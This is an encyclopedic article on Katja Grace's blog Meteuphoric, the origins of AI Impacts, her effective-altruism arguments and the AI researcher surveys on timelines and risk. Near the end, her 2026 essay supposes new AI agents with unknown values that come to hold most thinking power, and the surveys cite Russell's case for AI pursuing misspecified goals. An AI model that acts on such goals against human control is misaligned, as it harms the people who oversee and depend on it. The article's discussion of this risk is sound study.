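# Katja Grace's blog Meteuphoric, 2013–2019, and its links to AI Impacts

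## The blog, its author and the founding of AI Impacts

Meteuphoric is the personal blog of Katja Grace, a researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and its possible effects. She used it for short arguments on many subjects, including charity, social motives and the history of invention. She wrote it on WordPress for years before moving to a new blog in October 2020. By 2014 she was doing research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI. That year she and Paul Christiano, who often collaborated with MIRI, started AI Impacts, a research project on questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions.

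The blog and the project are easy to confuse because Grace wrote for both, AI Impacts had its own blog, and in later years she sometimes posted the same text on several sites.

### The posts

Two posts give a fair idea of the blog's form. In *In praise of pretending to really try*, Grace answers a complaint from inside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with the resources available. In *A critique of effective altruism*, Ben Kuhn described actually trying as looking at the things that improve the world, working out which does the most, and then doing it. He thought much of the movement was only "pretending to actually try". Grace defines the terms, says that effective altruists should get better at pretending rather than give it up, and spends the rest of the post defending that claim. The post is under a thousand words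 long and contains no data. Its argument rests on definitions and on what most readers already know about belonging to a group.

*Why did everything take so long* starts from the puzzle that humans have been "behaviorally modern" for about 50,000 years, yet apparently went something like a thousand lifetimes without rope. Grace finds this puzzling because anyone spending even one day in the wilderness would want some. She then lists possible explanations. Listing every candidate answer side by side later became a standard format at AI Impacts too.

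Her subjects ranged well beyond these. *Katja Grace*, a short profile from the Lifeboat Foundation, lists several other pieces, including "Why do 'respectable' women want dead husbands?", "When is investment procrastination?" and "Free will isn't a concept (unless you mean determinism)". Conformity and self-deception come up more than once ("Externalizing between conformers" is one title), and the posts on effective altruism grew out of the same interest. None of the titles in the profile mentions AI.

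### Grace's research and MIRI

Grace took a science degree at the Australian National University and, as she writes on her website, *Katja Grace*, studied human ecology and science communication. *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, an early piece of her research, concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist. The "Great Filter" is whatever makes it so rare for dead matter to become a civilization visible across space. It may lie behind humanity, if life hardly ever starts, or ahead of it, if civilizations at our stage usually die out.

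Grace's main point, as Lifeboat Foundation summarizes it, was that three rival rules for this kind of inference basically agree that the steps still ahead are larger than we would otherwise think. The self-indication assumption, for example, favours hypotheses on which more observers are in your situation. Many more planets reach our stage if the filter lies mostly ahead than if it lies mostly behind, so our existence counts in favour of a filter ahead. Human extinction is one form that filter could take.

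That conclusion is close to MIRI's concerns, though MIRI approached them differently. MIRI's stated mission is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, and it specialized in technical research. Its researchers asked which parts of the problem they still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler, and then, as MIRI explains, built mathematical models of the simplified case. Grace, a part-time researcher there by early 2015, worked instead mostly on when advanced AI might come, how fast, and how anyone could tell.

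### The "Superintelligence" reading group

Grace's most public job for MIRI in 2014 was running a reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what may happen when machines surpass humans in general intelligence. The group met on LessWrong, a public forum about human reasoning and AI, where she announced it at the end of August in *Superintelligence reading group*. She also invited effective altruists, presenting it as a chance to check whether AI deserved the attention their movement gave it.

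The group discussed the book in the comments on weekly posts. Starting on 15 September, a new post on about half a chapter went up every Monday at 6 p.m. Pacific time. Grace summarized the chapter, added notes and asked questions, and readers added their own. She wrote for people who had fallen behind as well as for experts, and gave page numbers so that nobody had to read everything. A feedback form, *Superintelligence reading group survey*, asked readers which parts they liked best, with options including "Another view" and "In depth investigations". MIRI planned to turn her notes into a reading guide.

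There were 29 weekly instalments, which took the group to the end of March 2015. The first drew 233 comments, according to LessWrong's *Reading group* page. The third drew 139 and the fifth 114, and by late November a post was getting about 50. Participation in reading groups usually declines like this, and 50 comments on half a chapter in the eleventh week is still a lively discussion.

The early weeks covered topics that Grace would soon work on at AI Impacts. Week two was on forecasting AI, and week six was on how quickly a machine might go from roughly human ability to far greater ability. For the first meeting, she had promised a discussion of what a reasonable person should infer from the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

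### How posts travelled

LessWrong also mattered to Meteuphoric because Grace crossposted from it to LessWrong, which already had its own readers, voting and comment threads. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, could serve the same purpose.

The gain varied widely. The LessWrong copy of *Why did everything take so long* has a long thread, still growing in 2025, in which readers propose their own answers. Some include historical detail, such as an account of the hand-held mould that let Gutenberg cast type to an exact size. The question also spread without Grace's help. On 3 January 2018 a user of MetaFilter, a general-interest discussion site with no particular tie to AI or philosophy, posted it under the title *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018). The first reply suggested that prehistoric inventors kept trade secrets. By contrast, the LessWrong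 copy of *In praise of pretending to really try* has a single comment. A puzzle that anyone can attempt seems to have spread further than advice to one movement, though two posts are weak evidence of a general pattern.

### The start of AI Impacts

By its own account, AI Impacts grew out of a broader experiment in assessing the priority of different philanthropic causes, "using structured arguments and iterative discussion". Grace and Christiano narrowed the project to AI risk, one cause among others, when they saw how little research or documentation existed on considerations that mattered to so many decisions, including their own. At the same time, they replaced the structured arguments, which they call fragile, with a "more forgiving 'knowledge web'". By fragile they presumably meant that changing one premise in a chain of reasoning affects everything that follows from it, whereas an author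 can correct one page in a web without having to revise the rest.

AI Impacts launched at a good time. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* places the launch in the same year as the publication of *Superintelligence* and the founding of the Future of Life Institute, another organization concerned with AI risk, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were bringing the subject to a wider public.

Christiano and Grace created the first version of the website together. MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) reports that a donor then gave money specifically to improve it, and MIRI worked with them both to move the content to a sturdier platform. The new site opened in January 2015, with Grace and Christiano as its only authors.

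Grace (2015) set out the two premises of AI Impacts in *The AI Impacts Blog*, a 9 January post on the project's new blog. One is that the details of AI's arrival matter, because having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. The other is that existing data and reasoning can improve people's guesses about those details. For instance, researchers can track progress in subfields of AI or estimate how much computing hardware the human brain represents.

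Her method was to break each large question into smaller ones until she reached one that somebody could look up. For example, whether AI will pass human level in a sudden jump or by small steps depends partly on whether AI software often jumps, which leads to the question of when any technology does. One way to approach that question is to ask why explosives jumped when nuclear weapons arrived. Two further posts that AI Impacts (2015) published on the same day were about explosives, and the study of technological jumps became one of the project's main lines of work.

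This method is weakest at using the small answers to answer the large question. Grace more or less conceded this six years later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). She named one page as among the places where AI Impacts had "got closest to saying something at a higher level". The page listed all the arguments she and her colleagues had heard for very fast progress around the point of human-level AI, along with the counterarguments they could think of.

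### Pages and posts

Grace described the site as a brief encyclopedia of "semi-original" forecasting research. Each page covered one question or body of evidence, and she and Christiano planned to keep revising it as new findings and objections came in. The project's blog was meant to show readers the most interesting findings, which might otherwise get lost among the pages, and was also a place for speculation and news.

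The AI Impacts page on the cost of hardware equivalent to the human brain shows what an entry was like. It opens with two estimates. Such hardware probably costs between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion if measured by calculations per second, and between $200 million and $7 billion if measured by how fast a computer moves information internally. The first range is so wide that it's nearly useless to a forecaster. The second spans only a factor of 35, but it helps only those who accept that moving information is the right thing to compare. A Meteuphoric post would have spent its length on whether it is, while the encyclopedia page records both estimates in a form that a later researcher can correct.

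AI Impacts sometimes published the same material as both a page and a blog post. In July 2015 Grace wrote to Steve Potter, a neuroengineer in Atlanta, to ask what neuroscience might contribute to AI. On 13 July AI Impacts published a page recording the conversation and a blog post describing how she had come across an old article of Potter's and why she had contacted him.

Other blog posts from that spring and summer were about predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and drew on a collection MIRI had compiled some years earlier. In 2016, Grace led a survey for the project that collected new predictions from machine learning researchers.

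AI Impacts ran on little money at first. In July 2015 it announced two grants to support work until September, one of $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and one from the Future of Life Institute. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, the project had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Another version of the entry also lists $250,000 from the Future Fund. Apart from Open Philanthropy's, nearly all the dated grants were made in 2020 or later.

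### After 2019

In October 2020 Grace moved to World Spirit Sock Puppet, a blog she had built herself. In *Yet another world spirit sock puppet*, Grace (2020) admitted that she didn't fully understand how it worked, but found this a "freer non-understanding" than she had had with WordPress or Tumblr, where she kept a second blog, Worldly Positions. She compared it to not knowing why your cake is still liquid, rather than why your computer won't recognize the printer. She planned to write on the new site and crosspost to the older blogs when a post suited them.

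This makes the origin of later texts harder to trace. The LessWrong copy of that announcement is labelled "Meteuphoric", although its first line gives the new blog as the source. "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior", from March 2021, is on World Spirit Sock Puppet, the AI Impacts blog and the EA Forum.

Grace still uses both old names, Meteuphoric and Worldly Positions, for sections of her Substack newsletter, World Spirit Sock Stack. She posts there irregularly. Her archive has twelve entries from mid-May 2024 to the start of June 2025, seven of them from the first six weeks.

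By October 2023, AI Impacts had grown to four full-time staff and was still based at MIRI. The AI Impacts blog was fairly active in 2024 but had only one post in 2025, on 31 October, in which Grace answered questions about the methods of the organization's expert surveys. The previous post dates from December 2024.

Grace published a new essay, *AI*, in the Meteuphoric section on 25 April 2026. In it, she asks why this technology should be more worrying than earlier ones and gives two reasons (Grace, 2026). The first is that AI industrializes thinking. Useful thought used to come only from human brains, so it was slow to scale up and each person had one brain's worth. She expects that there will soon be far more of it, much cheaper, and that a few could hold most of it. The second is that AI developers are making new agents, which she prefers to call "guys", with goals of their own. People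 can create them in enormous numbers, and nobody knows their values well.

Grace thinks each of these changes would be a big deal, but that probably none would threaten extinction by itself. A vast supply of cheap thinking would even be "actively great". She sees the danger in the combination, because most of the new thinking is likely to end up with the new agents, whose values don't favour a long human future. Her argument depends mostly on this step, which she supports by observing that agents are worth more than tools, so companies are racing to build them. But companies will also want to stay in charge of what they build, and if they manage it, the new thinking will end up with their owners, which by her account is bad but not fatal. Grace crossposted the essay to the AI Impacts blog.

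## Estimates and social motives in effective altruism

On 2 December 2013 Kuhn, who ran an effective altruist group at Harvard, published his critique of effective altruism. He called it "a huge red flag" that nobody else inside the movement had written a substantial one. His essay ranges from population ethics to the failures of communism. Grace responded on Meteuphoric to the part about motives.

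### Pretending to really try

Kuhn gave the example of his own earlier plan to improve the world by writing software that checks informal mathematical proofs, so that more people could learn higher mathematics. Programming and higher mathematics "happened to be the two things that I was best at". He called this pretending to try, which means responding to social pressure to improve the world by taking the first idea that comes to mind. Running the Harvard group was closer to actually trying. He was a comparatively bad leader and didn't enjoy it much, but he did it because he thought it did more good.

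Kuhn thought effective altruists knew this distinction but did not go beyond it. In his view, they found options that looked acceptable by the movement's standards, then chose among them for reasons that had little to do with doing good. Many gave to the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, although by Kuhn's account GiveWell had settled on global health only because no other cause had enough data. He granted that this was still better than what most people do, but he worried about what he called epistemic inertia, in which people who hold a belief because of social pressure are slow to drop it when the evidence changes.

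Grace's reply begins with three definitions.

- Really trying means putting all your effort into the actions that you believe have the highest expected value for your goals. (Expected value is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.)
- Pretending to try means choosing actions in order to give observers the impression that you are trying.
- Pretending to really try means doing this in front of observers with stricter standards, who ask whether you are making a real effort and whether you have picked what you should expect to do the most good.

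Kuhn's terms were slightly different. He complained about people stopping too early, which would include a donor who lazily settles on the first decent charity with nobody watching, but that donor isn't pretending in Grace's sense. In a later interview, *Ben Kuhn on the effective altruist movement*, he came closer to her version. He said that people who used to want to look good to outsiders now wanted to look good to the movement, which he thought was an improvement because the movement is harder to fool. His example was PlayPumps, merry-go-rounds that pumped water in poor countries. They attracted money and celebrity endorsements even though they were expensive and kept breaking down, and Kuhn doubted that effective altruists would ever have backed them.

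Grace argues that communities change what their members do because people copy one another and care what others think. Both depend on behaviour that others can see, so most of what a person does because they belong to a community will be visible, and they will do it partly to be seen. On her definitions, much of it is therefore pretending.

Her next premise is that these actions are worth having, because people who gave up pretending wouldn't start really trying. Telling them to be sincere doesn't help, because if Kuhn's readers try harder after he criticizes them, they are still responding to social pressure and are just pretending better.

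A community can change what people must do to look sincere. Giving some money to any charity was once enough to look as if you were trying. After enough people pointed out that this often failed to achieve what donors said they wanted, donors had to do better to convince others or themselves. Grace concludes that critics should keep naming concrete things that a sincere person would do, until nobody can look sincere without doing them. She grants that someone who really tries will do better than someone who pretends to, but she doesn't think a movement can get many sincere people by demanding sincerity.

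Grace offers no evidence on whether pretenders would otherwise do less. A LessWrong reader supplied a little in a separate discussion of Kuhn's essay. This reader had wanted to be a college professor and, after discovering effective altruism, unconsciously looked for altruistic reasons to become one, which is the behavior Kuhn criticized. But the reader also planned to give away about 30% of the salary, having previously planned to give nothing, and later switched to a career in web development that seemed to do more good. This is only one person's account, but it fits Grace's premise well.

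Her argument is weaker when valuable work is invisible. Suppose a member spends six months checking the figures behind a popular charity and finds them correct, so nothing changes and nobody notices. A higher standard could still cover this work if the checker publishes the result and others learn to admire such checking. It can't do much for someone who quietly drops a project because another group would run it better, since publicizing the decision would end the discretion and might hurt the other group's chances. So pretending to try is almost as good as really trying only where observers can check most of what matters.

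There were signs at the time that the movement did favour what was visible. In *Another critique of effective altruism*, Steinhardt (2014) complained that it gave too much attention to "tried and true" options, above all earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate). Finance and software have clear application procedures and steady promotions, and the money is constant encouragement, whereas an academic may wait many years to learn whether their work did any good. Steinhardt attributed the preference to what keeps people motivated, but having an audience would also push people towards these options.

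Grace's plan also needs somebody to find flaws in the pretence, and a community may not appreciate the person who does. The only commenter on the LessWrong copy of her post suggested that members can really try by staying in their community while opposing how it does things. Kuhn had just done this. He later said in the interview that pretending was still a problem but "probably not huge in the scheme of things".

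### The price of a meat meal

In 2014 Grace asked on Meteuphoric when an effective altruist should be vegetarian. She wasn't vegetarian, because she didn't think vegetarianism was an effective way to be altruistic. She crossposted the piece to the EA Forum, where it drew 56 comments.

Grace thought vegetarians should ask whether the same sacrifice could do more good elsewhere. She thought most of them instead compared the animal's suffering with their own pleasure in eating it, and the suffering was obviously larger. She imagined a friend who gives to whatever charity has a tin in the shop, because this is better than buying donuts. The friend is right about the donuts but could send the money to a better charity. Grace treated inconvenience the same way. Someone willing to put up with tofu could instead eat cheaply and donate a few dollars per meal, or sometimes work through a five-minute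 break.

One way to decide whether to eat a meat meal is to estimate what it would cost to do as much good as skipping it. Under this rule, someone who would pay more than that for the pleasure of eating the meat eats it and does the good some other way.

Grace started with assumptions that made the meal look as harmful as she reasonably could. She chose chicken because chickens live badly and each one makes few meals. The meal contains 200 calories of chicken, a bit more than a Chipotle burrito. She assumed that every 800 calories eaten leads to one more chicken being farmed, so the meal adds a quarter of a chicken's life. Farmers slaughter these birds at 35 to 49 days, so a quarter of a life is about 12.5 days at most. She then counted a day of chicken suffering as equal to losing a day of good human life.

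Buying 12.5 days of human life cost $1.94 through the Against Malaria Foundation, if saving a life means saving 52 years. For the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats people for parasitic worms, the median estimate among GiveWell's staff was $5,936 per life, with a life counted as 37 years. At that rate, 12.5 days cost $5.49 (5,936 × 12.5 ÷ (37 × 365.25)).

Grace then listed six reasons why skipping the meal might do less good than this, and guessed a discount for each.

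| Reason for the discount | Factor | Price of the meal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (before any discount) | | $1.94–5.49 |
| Chickens have small brains | 0.05 | $0.097–0.27 |
| If one person buys less meat, others buy more | 0.5 | $0.049–0.14 |
| Growing vegetables harms animals too | 0.9 | $0.044–0.12 |
| Estimates usually look worse after careful checking | 0.9 | $0.039–0.11 |
| The chickens' lives may be worth living | 0.2 | $0.008–0.022 |
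| Helping animals does little for the far future | 0.1 | $0.0008–0.002 |

The discounts multiply to about 0.0004. Grace thought she would often pay at least a couple of dollars extra to eat meat, so on her figures a vegetarian meal would have meant giving up that much pleasure to do good that she could buy elsewhere for a fifth of a cent.

The price depends almost entirely on three guesses, the discounts for small brains, lives worth living and the far future. Setting all three to 1 raises it a thousandfold, to about $0.79–2.22. That is close to the couple of dollars Grace would pay, so the choice becomes a toss-up. Nobody can look these three numbers up, and using them commits her to other judgments about value. One commenter calculated that, because humans live about 600 times as long as farmed chickens, counting a day of a chicken's life as 0.05 of a human day makes one human life worth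 12,000 chicken lives.

The charity figures were also uncertain. Two estimates by one GiveWell staff member put the price of the meal through SCI between $1.40 and $45.98 before any discounts. At the top of that range, with all but the three large discounts applied, the meal costs nearly $19, which would mean Grace should have skipped the chicken.

She also compared the meal with donations to animal charities, but seems to have made a mistake. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that the Humane League, which persuades people to become vegetarian, spared 3.4 animals per dollar, so sparing a quarter of a chicken would cost about 8 cents. Grace cut this to $0.0003 by applying every discount except the one for the far future, which she left out because it doesn't apply when comparing two ways of helping animals. But the discounts for small brains and for lives worth living don't apply there either,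 because a quarter of a chicken's life is worth the same whether a diner or a charity spares it. The price should therefore have stayed at several cents.

Correcting this helps her case. Several cents is still far below two dollars, and the comparison no longer depends on how much anyone thinks a chicken matters. The evaluators' figure would have to be about 25 times too optimistic before skipping the meal became the better option for her. Grace did note that paying others to give up meat so that you can eat it might be hypocritical.

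All these prices date from 2014, and such estimates had already changed a lot by then. Steinhardt recounts that in 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said $200 could save a life, a figure that turned out to be far too low. GiveWell later estimated that saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation cost up to $1,600, and expected that figure to rise. Grace's $1.94 implies a little under $3,000 per life. GiveWell has since taken deworming off its list of top charities, and its estimates for saving a life have stayed in the thousands of dollars. The price of the meal rises in proportion to the cost of saving a life, so even a doubling would matter little next to a factor of a thousand that comes from three guesses.

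### Objections to the calculation

One commenter agreed that vegetarianism doesn't follow automatically from the movement's principles, but pointed out that all six adjustments favour eating meat and that Grace could have found others that don't. Life on a factory farm may be worse than a painless death, the commenter argued, in which case sparing an animal a day of it is worth more than a day of human life. Vegetarian food also becomes less of a sacrifice with practice. And farmed animals eat crops, so the discount for vegetables is probably in the wrong direction. This last objection looks right, though it changes the price only slightly.

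Another reader replied that Grace had been generous to the vegetarian from the start, by choosing chicken and giving a chicken's suffering the same weight as a human's loss. This is a fair defence of the prices before the discounts, but the first discount removes 95% of that generosity, so it is a poor defence of the final price.

A second objection was that if you don't eat an animal, you can be fairly sure you haven't added to its suffering, whereas a compensating donation does good only if a long chain of estimates is correct. The reply was that people using common sense still have to judge magnitudes, because they do things with bad effects all the time and someone has to say how bad this one is. The same reader, whose family had some involvement in humane farming, suggested relying on fewer estimates by paying the extra cost of giving another chicken a decent life. The reader guessed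 that this would cost one to two times the price of the chicken, or 15 to 30% of the price of a burrito. That is several times Grace's figure for improving chickens' lives but less than the couple of dollars she would pay, and the method needs no exchange rate between chickens and people.

Several commenters rejected trading harm for good at all. One asked whether someone who hates an ex-girlfriend enough to pay an assassin $6,000 may kill her and give the $6,000 to SCI. Grace had listed belief in a moral difference between acts and omissions as one reason to abstain despite her calculation.

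The most practical objection was that hardly anyone makes the trade. One commenter had heard three people propose it, none of whom had changed what they gave. Others knew of exceptions, and one had spent several months giving animal charities a euro for every euro spent on animal products. Grace accepted that people have to redirect the sacrifice deliberately, and that those who can't should perhaps not eat meat.

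Grace's own account of communities also weakens her argument here. Friends at dinner can see someone refuse meat and do the same, but they can't see a donation made at home. Some commenters valued vegetarianism mainly because it starts conversations about how people treat animals. Grace mentioned this benefit but left it out of her calculation, which covers only the animals spared when one person doesn't eat meat.

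### The defence of rough numbers

Grace gives her general answer to complaints about unreliable estimates in *Estimation is the best we have*, a Meteuphoric post republished by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. She describes a common argument that if a proposal depends on measuring something hard to measure, we should do something else. This makes sense if the quantity is only a means to an end, but ignoring it can't help when it is the goal itself, as welfare is for someone trying to do good. She imagines a chief executive telling shareholders that nobody can know exactly which actions will raise the company's value, so the company will concentrate on ending meetings on time.

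Grace argues that if you expect a rule of thumb to increase welfare more than your best estimate would, you already have a better way of estimating welfare. This is hard to deny, but someone who avoids meat because they think simple rules go wrong less often than long multiplications is also estimating, and the argument doesn't show which method estimates better. Grace allows that intuition might judge probabilities better than explicit calculation does, though she hadn't seen evidence for that. If she did, she would want to turn the intuitions into numbers and combine them with other information.

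By January 2014, some effective altruists were using her title as a slogan. Steinhardt describes them making a bold claim, defending it with a quick heuristic when pressed, and then saying that "estimation is the best we have". He called this a conversation-stopper, because often they could have done some fairly easy background reading instead. Grace did some of this reading for the effect on other people's meat buying, where she cited a figure of 0.3 and used a more cautious 0.5. She cited no such figures for the three discounts that decide her result.

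### The Impact Purchase

In 2015 Grace and Christiano tried paying for good works after the fact. Christiano had proposed that anyone who does something good could issue a "certificate of impact" and sell it, to give altruists the kind of prices that businesses have. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Grace (2015) offered to spend $10,000 on such certificates over the year, in ten rounds of $1,000, and to buy less than half of each project's impact. They asked applicants to name the smallest sum for which they would be willing to undo the good they had done. The first round brought eight submissions, including party planning and a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. According to *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), the two buyers evaluated five and bought two. They left out mentoring because its value was too hard to assess, so an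 experiment that could have rewarded less visible work ran into the same difficulty as Grace's observers. Prices could also be strange, as when they paid $1,700 in the third round for a seventieth of the work of organizing an effective altruism group in Melbourne, which values the whole at $119,000. *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) reports that half the money was still unspent near the end of the year. By then they had dropped the auction, which was designed to make honest asking prices the best strategy, because it took everyone too much effort. Instead they were accepting a one-sentence description and a price, with some haggling.

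### Norms and the evolution of intelligence

In a 2018 post on what she called the Principled Intelligence Hypothesis, published on Meteuphoric and LessWrong, Grace proposed that technical intelligence came from enforcing social rules. One theory holds that human intelligence grew out of a contest between making such rules and getting around them. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Homo Hypocritus* that the main reason we have huge brains is "to hypocritically bend rules". Grace doubted this because, if intelligence evolved for evading rules, the cleverest people should enjoy ambiguous ones, yet many seem to hate them. An enforcer needs principles that cover cases nobody has thought of, and has to notice when behaviour doesn't fit them, which is close to what a scientist does with a theory.

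Grace's evidence was mostly a stereotype, and she admitted that she knew almost nothing of the literature and that her friends all thought she was wrong. One LessWrong reader thought very intelligent people are better at both sides of the contest. Grace raised a harder problem. Enforcing a norm benefits the whole group, while the enforcer bears the burden, so it isn't clear why evolution would favour people who are good at it. One answer from the comments was that enforcers choose their targets and use the rules against their rivals.

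## The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, working with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, asked machine learning researchers when computers would manage various tasks and jobs, when they would do everything better than people, and how good or bad that would be. The answers were rough estimates on a subject with little other evidence. Grace later wrote that the resulting paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

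That paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), gives the main findings. A page on AI Impacts' site, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), has the exact questions and many results that the paper leaves out. Grace's posts about the survey, including *Some survey results!* (2017) and *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), are on the AI Impacts blog, and Meteuphoric seems to have carried nothing about it. Readers mixed up the two blogs even then. A June 2017 review on Slate Star Codex, for example, pointed to "the author's blog AI Impacts".

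### The respondents and the questions

Grace and her colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Between early May and late June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation left out the survey's subject. The survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so the forecast for each particular task comes from only a few dozen people.

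The central question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labour, defined as the point when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

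These definitions are nearly the same. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

### How the answers became one forecast

For each of these dates, half of the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, though a typing error made the last figure 40 years for HLMI. Each person therefore supplied three points on a curve showing how the probability rises over time.

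Grace and colleagues fitted a cumulative gamma distribution to each person's three points by least squares, then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI within t years, the combined forecast for n respondents is F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

An average of this kind can differ a lot from a typical respondent's view. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years. But among respondents who named years, the median 10% point was 15 years away, and among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 1%. The early part of the curve therefore comes mostly from a minority who expected HLMI very soon. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement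 calls.

### The results

The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061. It gave the full automation of labour an even chance within 122 years, or by 2138, which is 77 years later even though full automation should come first.

The order of the questions may explain part of this. Before the question about full automation, respondents had estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about a very hard job may see obstacles that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. The median estimate for an even chance of automating AI research alone was 50 years, ten years longer than the median for machines that can do everything. It isn't clear which set of answers is closer to what researchers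 believed, and quoting only 2061 leaves out the later one.

Forecasts also depended on whether respondents named a year or gave a probability. Those who named a year gave a median of 40 years for an even chance of HLMI, while those who gave the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The difference was larger for automating the job of AI researcher. Respondents who named a year put an even chance at 50 years, while those who gave a probability put the chance within 50 years at only 10%. A statistical comparison in the paper implies that naming a year brought a person's predicted HLMI date about 29% closer. The two effects together could be very large. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

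The researchers knew of no good evidence on which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. This is a reasonable compromise, but the average looks more definite than the answers were.

Forecasts also differed greatly by where respondents had studied. Those with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America within 74. Their forecasts for truck driving were nearly the same, at 10.2 and 10.6 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted respondents' HLMI dates. If the forecasts depended mainly on expertise, one might expect experience to matter more than the continent of someone's first degree.

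Asked about the long-run effects of HLMI, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an "extremely good" outcome, 25% to a good one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to an "extremely bad" one, such as human extinction. In her notes on AI Impacts' page, Grace wrote that it is especially notable when scientists give such odds to a project they know well, though she added that this could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something".

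She also saw broad support for the arguments of people who worry about AI safety. The survey included a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a very capable system may pursue a goal that leaves out things people care about, with disastrous results. About 70% of respondents thought this at least a moderately important problem, and 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But 63% thought that working on Russell's problem was less valuable at that time than working on other problems in the field.

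### The later rounds

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey from late 2019 with results published in 2022, found an even chance that by 2060 machines would do "every or almost every task" humans can do. Grace repeated her own survey in 2022, and 738 researchers replied. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported a date of 2059, which a later paper on her survey gives as 2060.

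In the 2023 survey, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT had come out between the two rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two and had 2,778 respondents. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, gives 2116 as the date for full automation, so the gap between two nearly identical events had shrunk only from 77 years to 69. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

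AI Impacts summarises a 2024 round of the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Opinion on policy may also have moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

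### Who replied

Most of the researchers invited didn't reply, and those who did may have had unusual opinions. To check, Grace and colleagues compared public information about the 2016 respondents and a random sample of 399 people who hadn't replied. They called the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin small, but some of the differences in their table look larger than that. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, while respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years. Women made up 10% of non-respondents and 5% of respondents.

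These differences probably had little effect on the forecast HLMI date, because citations and seniority didn't predict respondents' answers. Region would have mattered more, but the regional shares were similar, with Asia accounting for 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents. The choice of conferences also seems to have mattered little. In a 2017 survey, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked almost the same question as one of Grace's. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in Grace's survey.

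Comparing careers can't detect people who didn't respond because of their opinions. This objection came up more often after the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. In an EA Forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter calculated that the payments alone had cost about $138,000, and suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and paying each more. Christiano asked how large the commenter thought the bias was.

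Grace answered the critics at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% to extinction or something similarly bad.

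This shows that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the figure. It shows less about researchers who find the subject silly and delete the email. Grace knew of a few such people, and an informal poll suggested that they might be about a tenth of those who don't reply. If that is right, including them would barely change the median. But the poll is far too small to settle this, and 85% of the invited researchers didn't reply, so the case against a large bias rests on plausibility.

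### What a 5% chance means

Other critics accepted the sample but questioned the number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the 2023 survey in the context of effective altruism, whose critics think that attention to speculative catastrophes distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Grace rejected the suspicion that she wanted to please funders, saying that money for this work was easy to find. She thought it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then deliberately introduce some.

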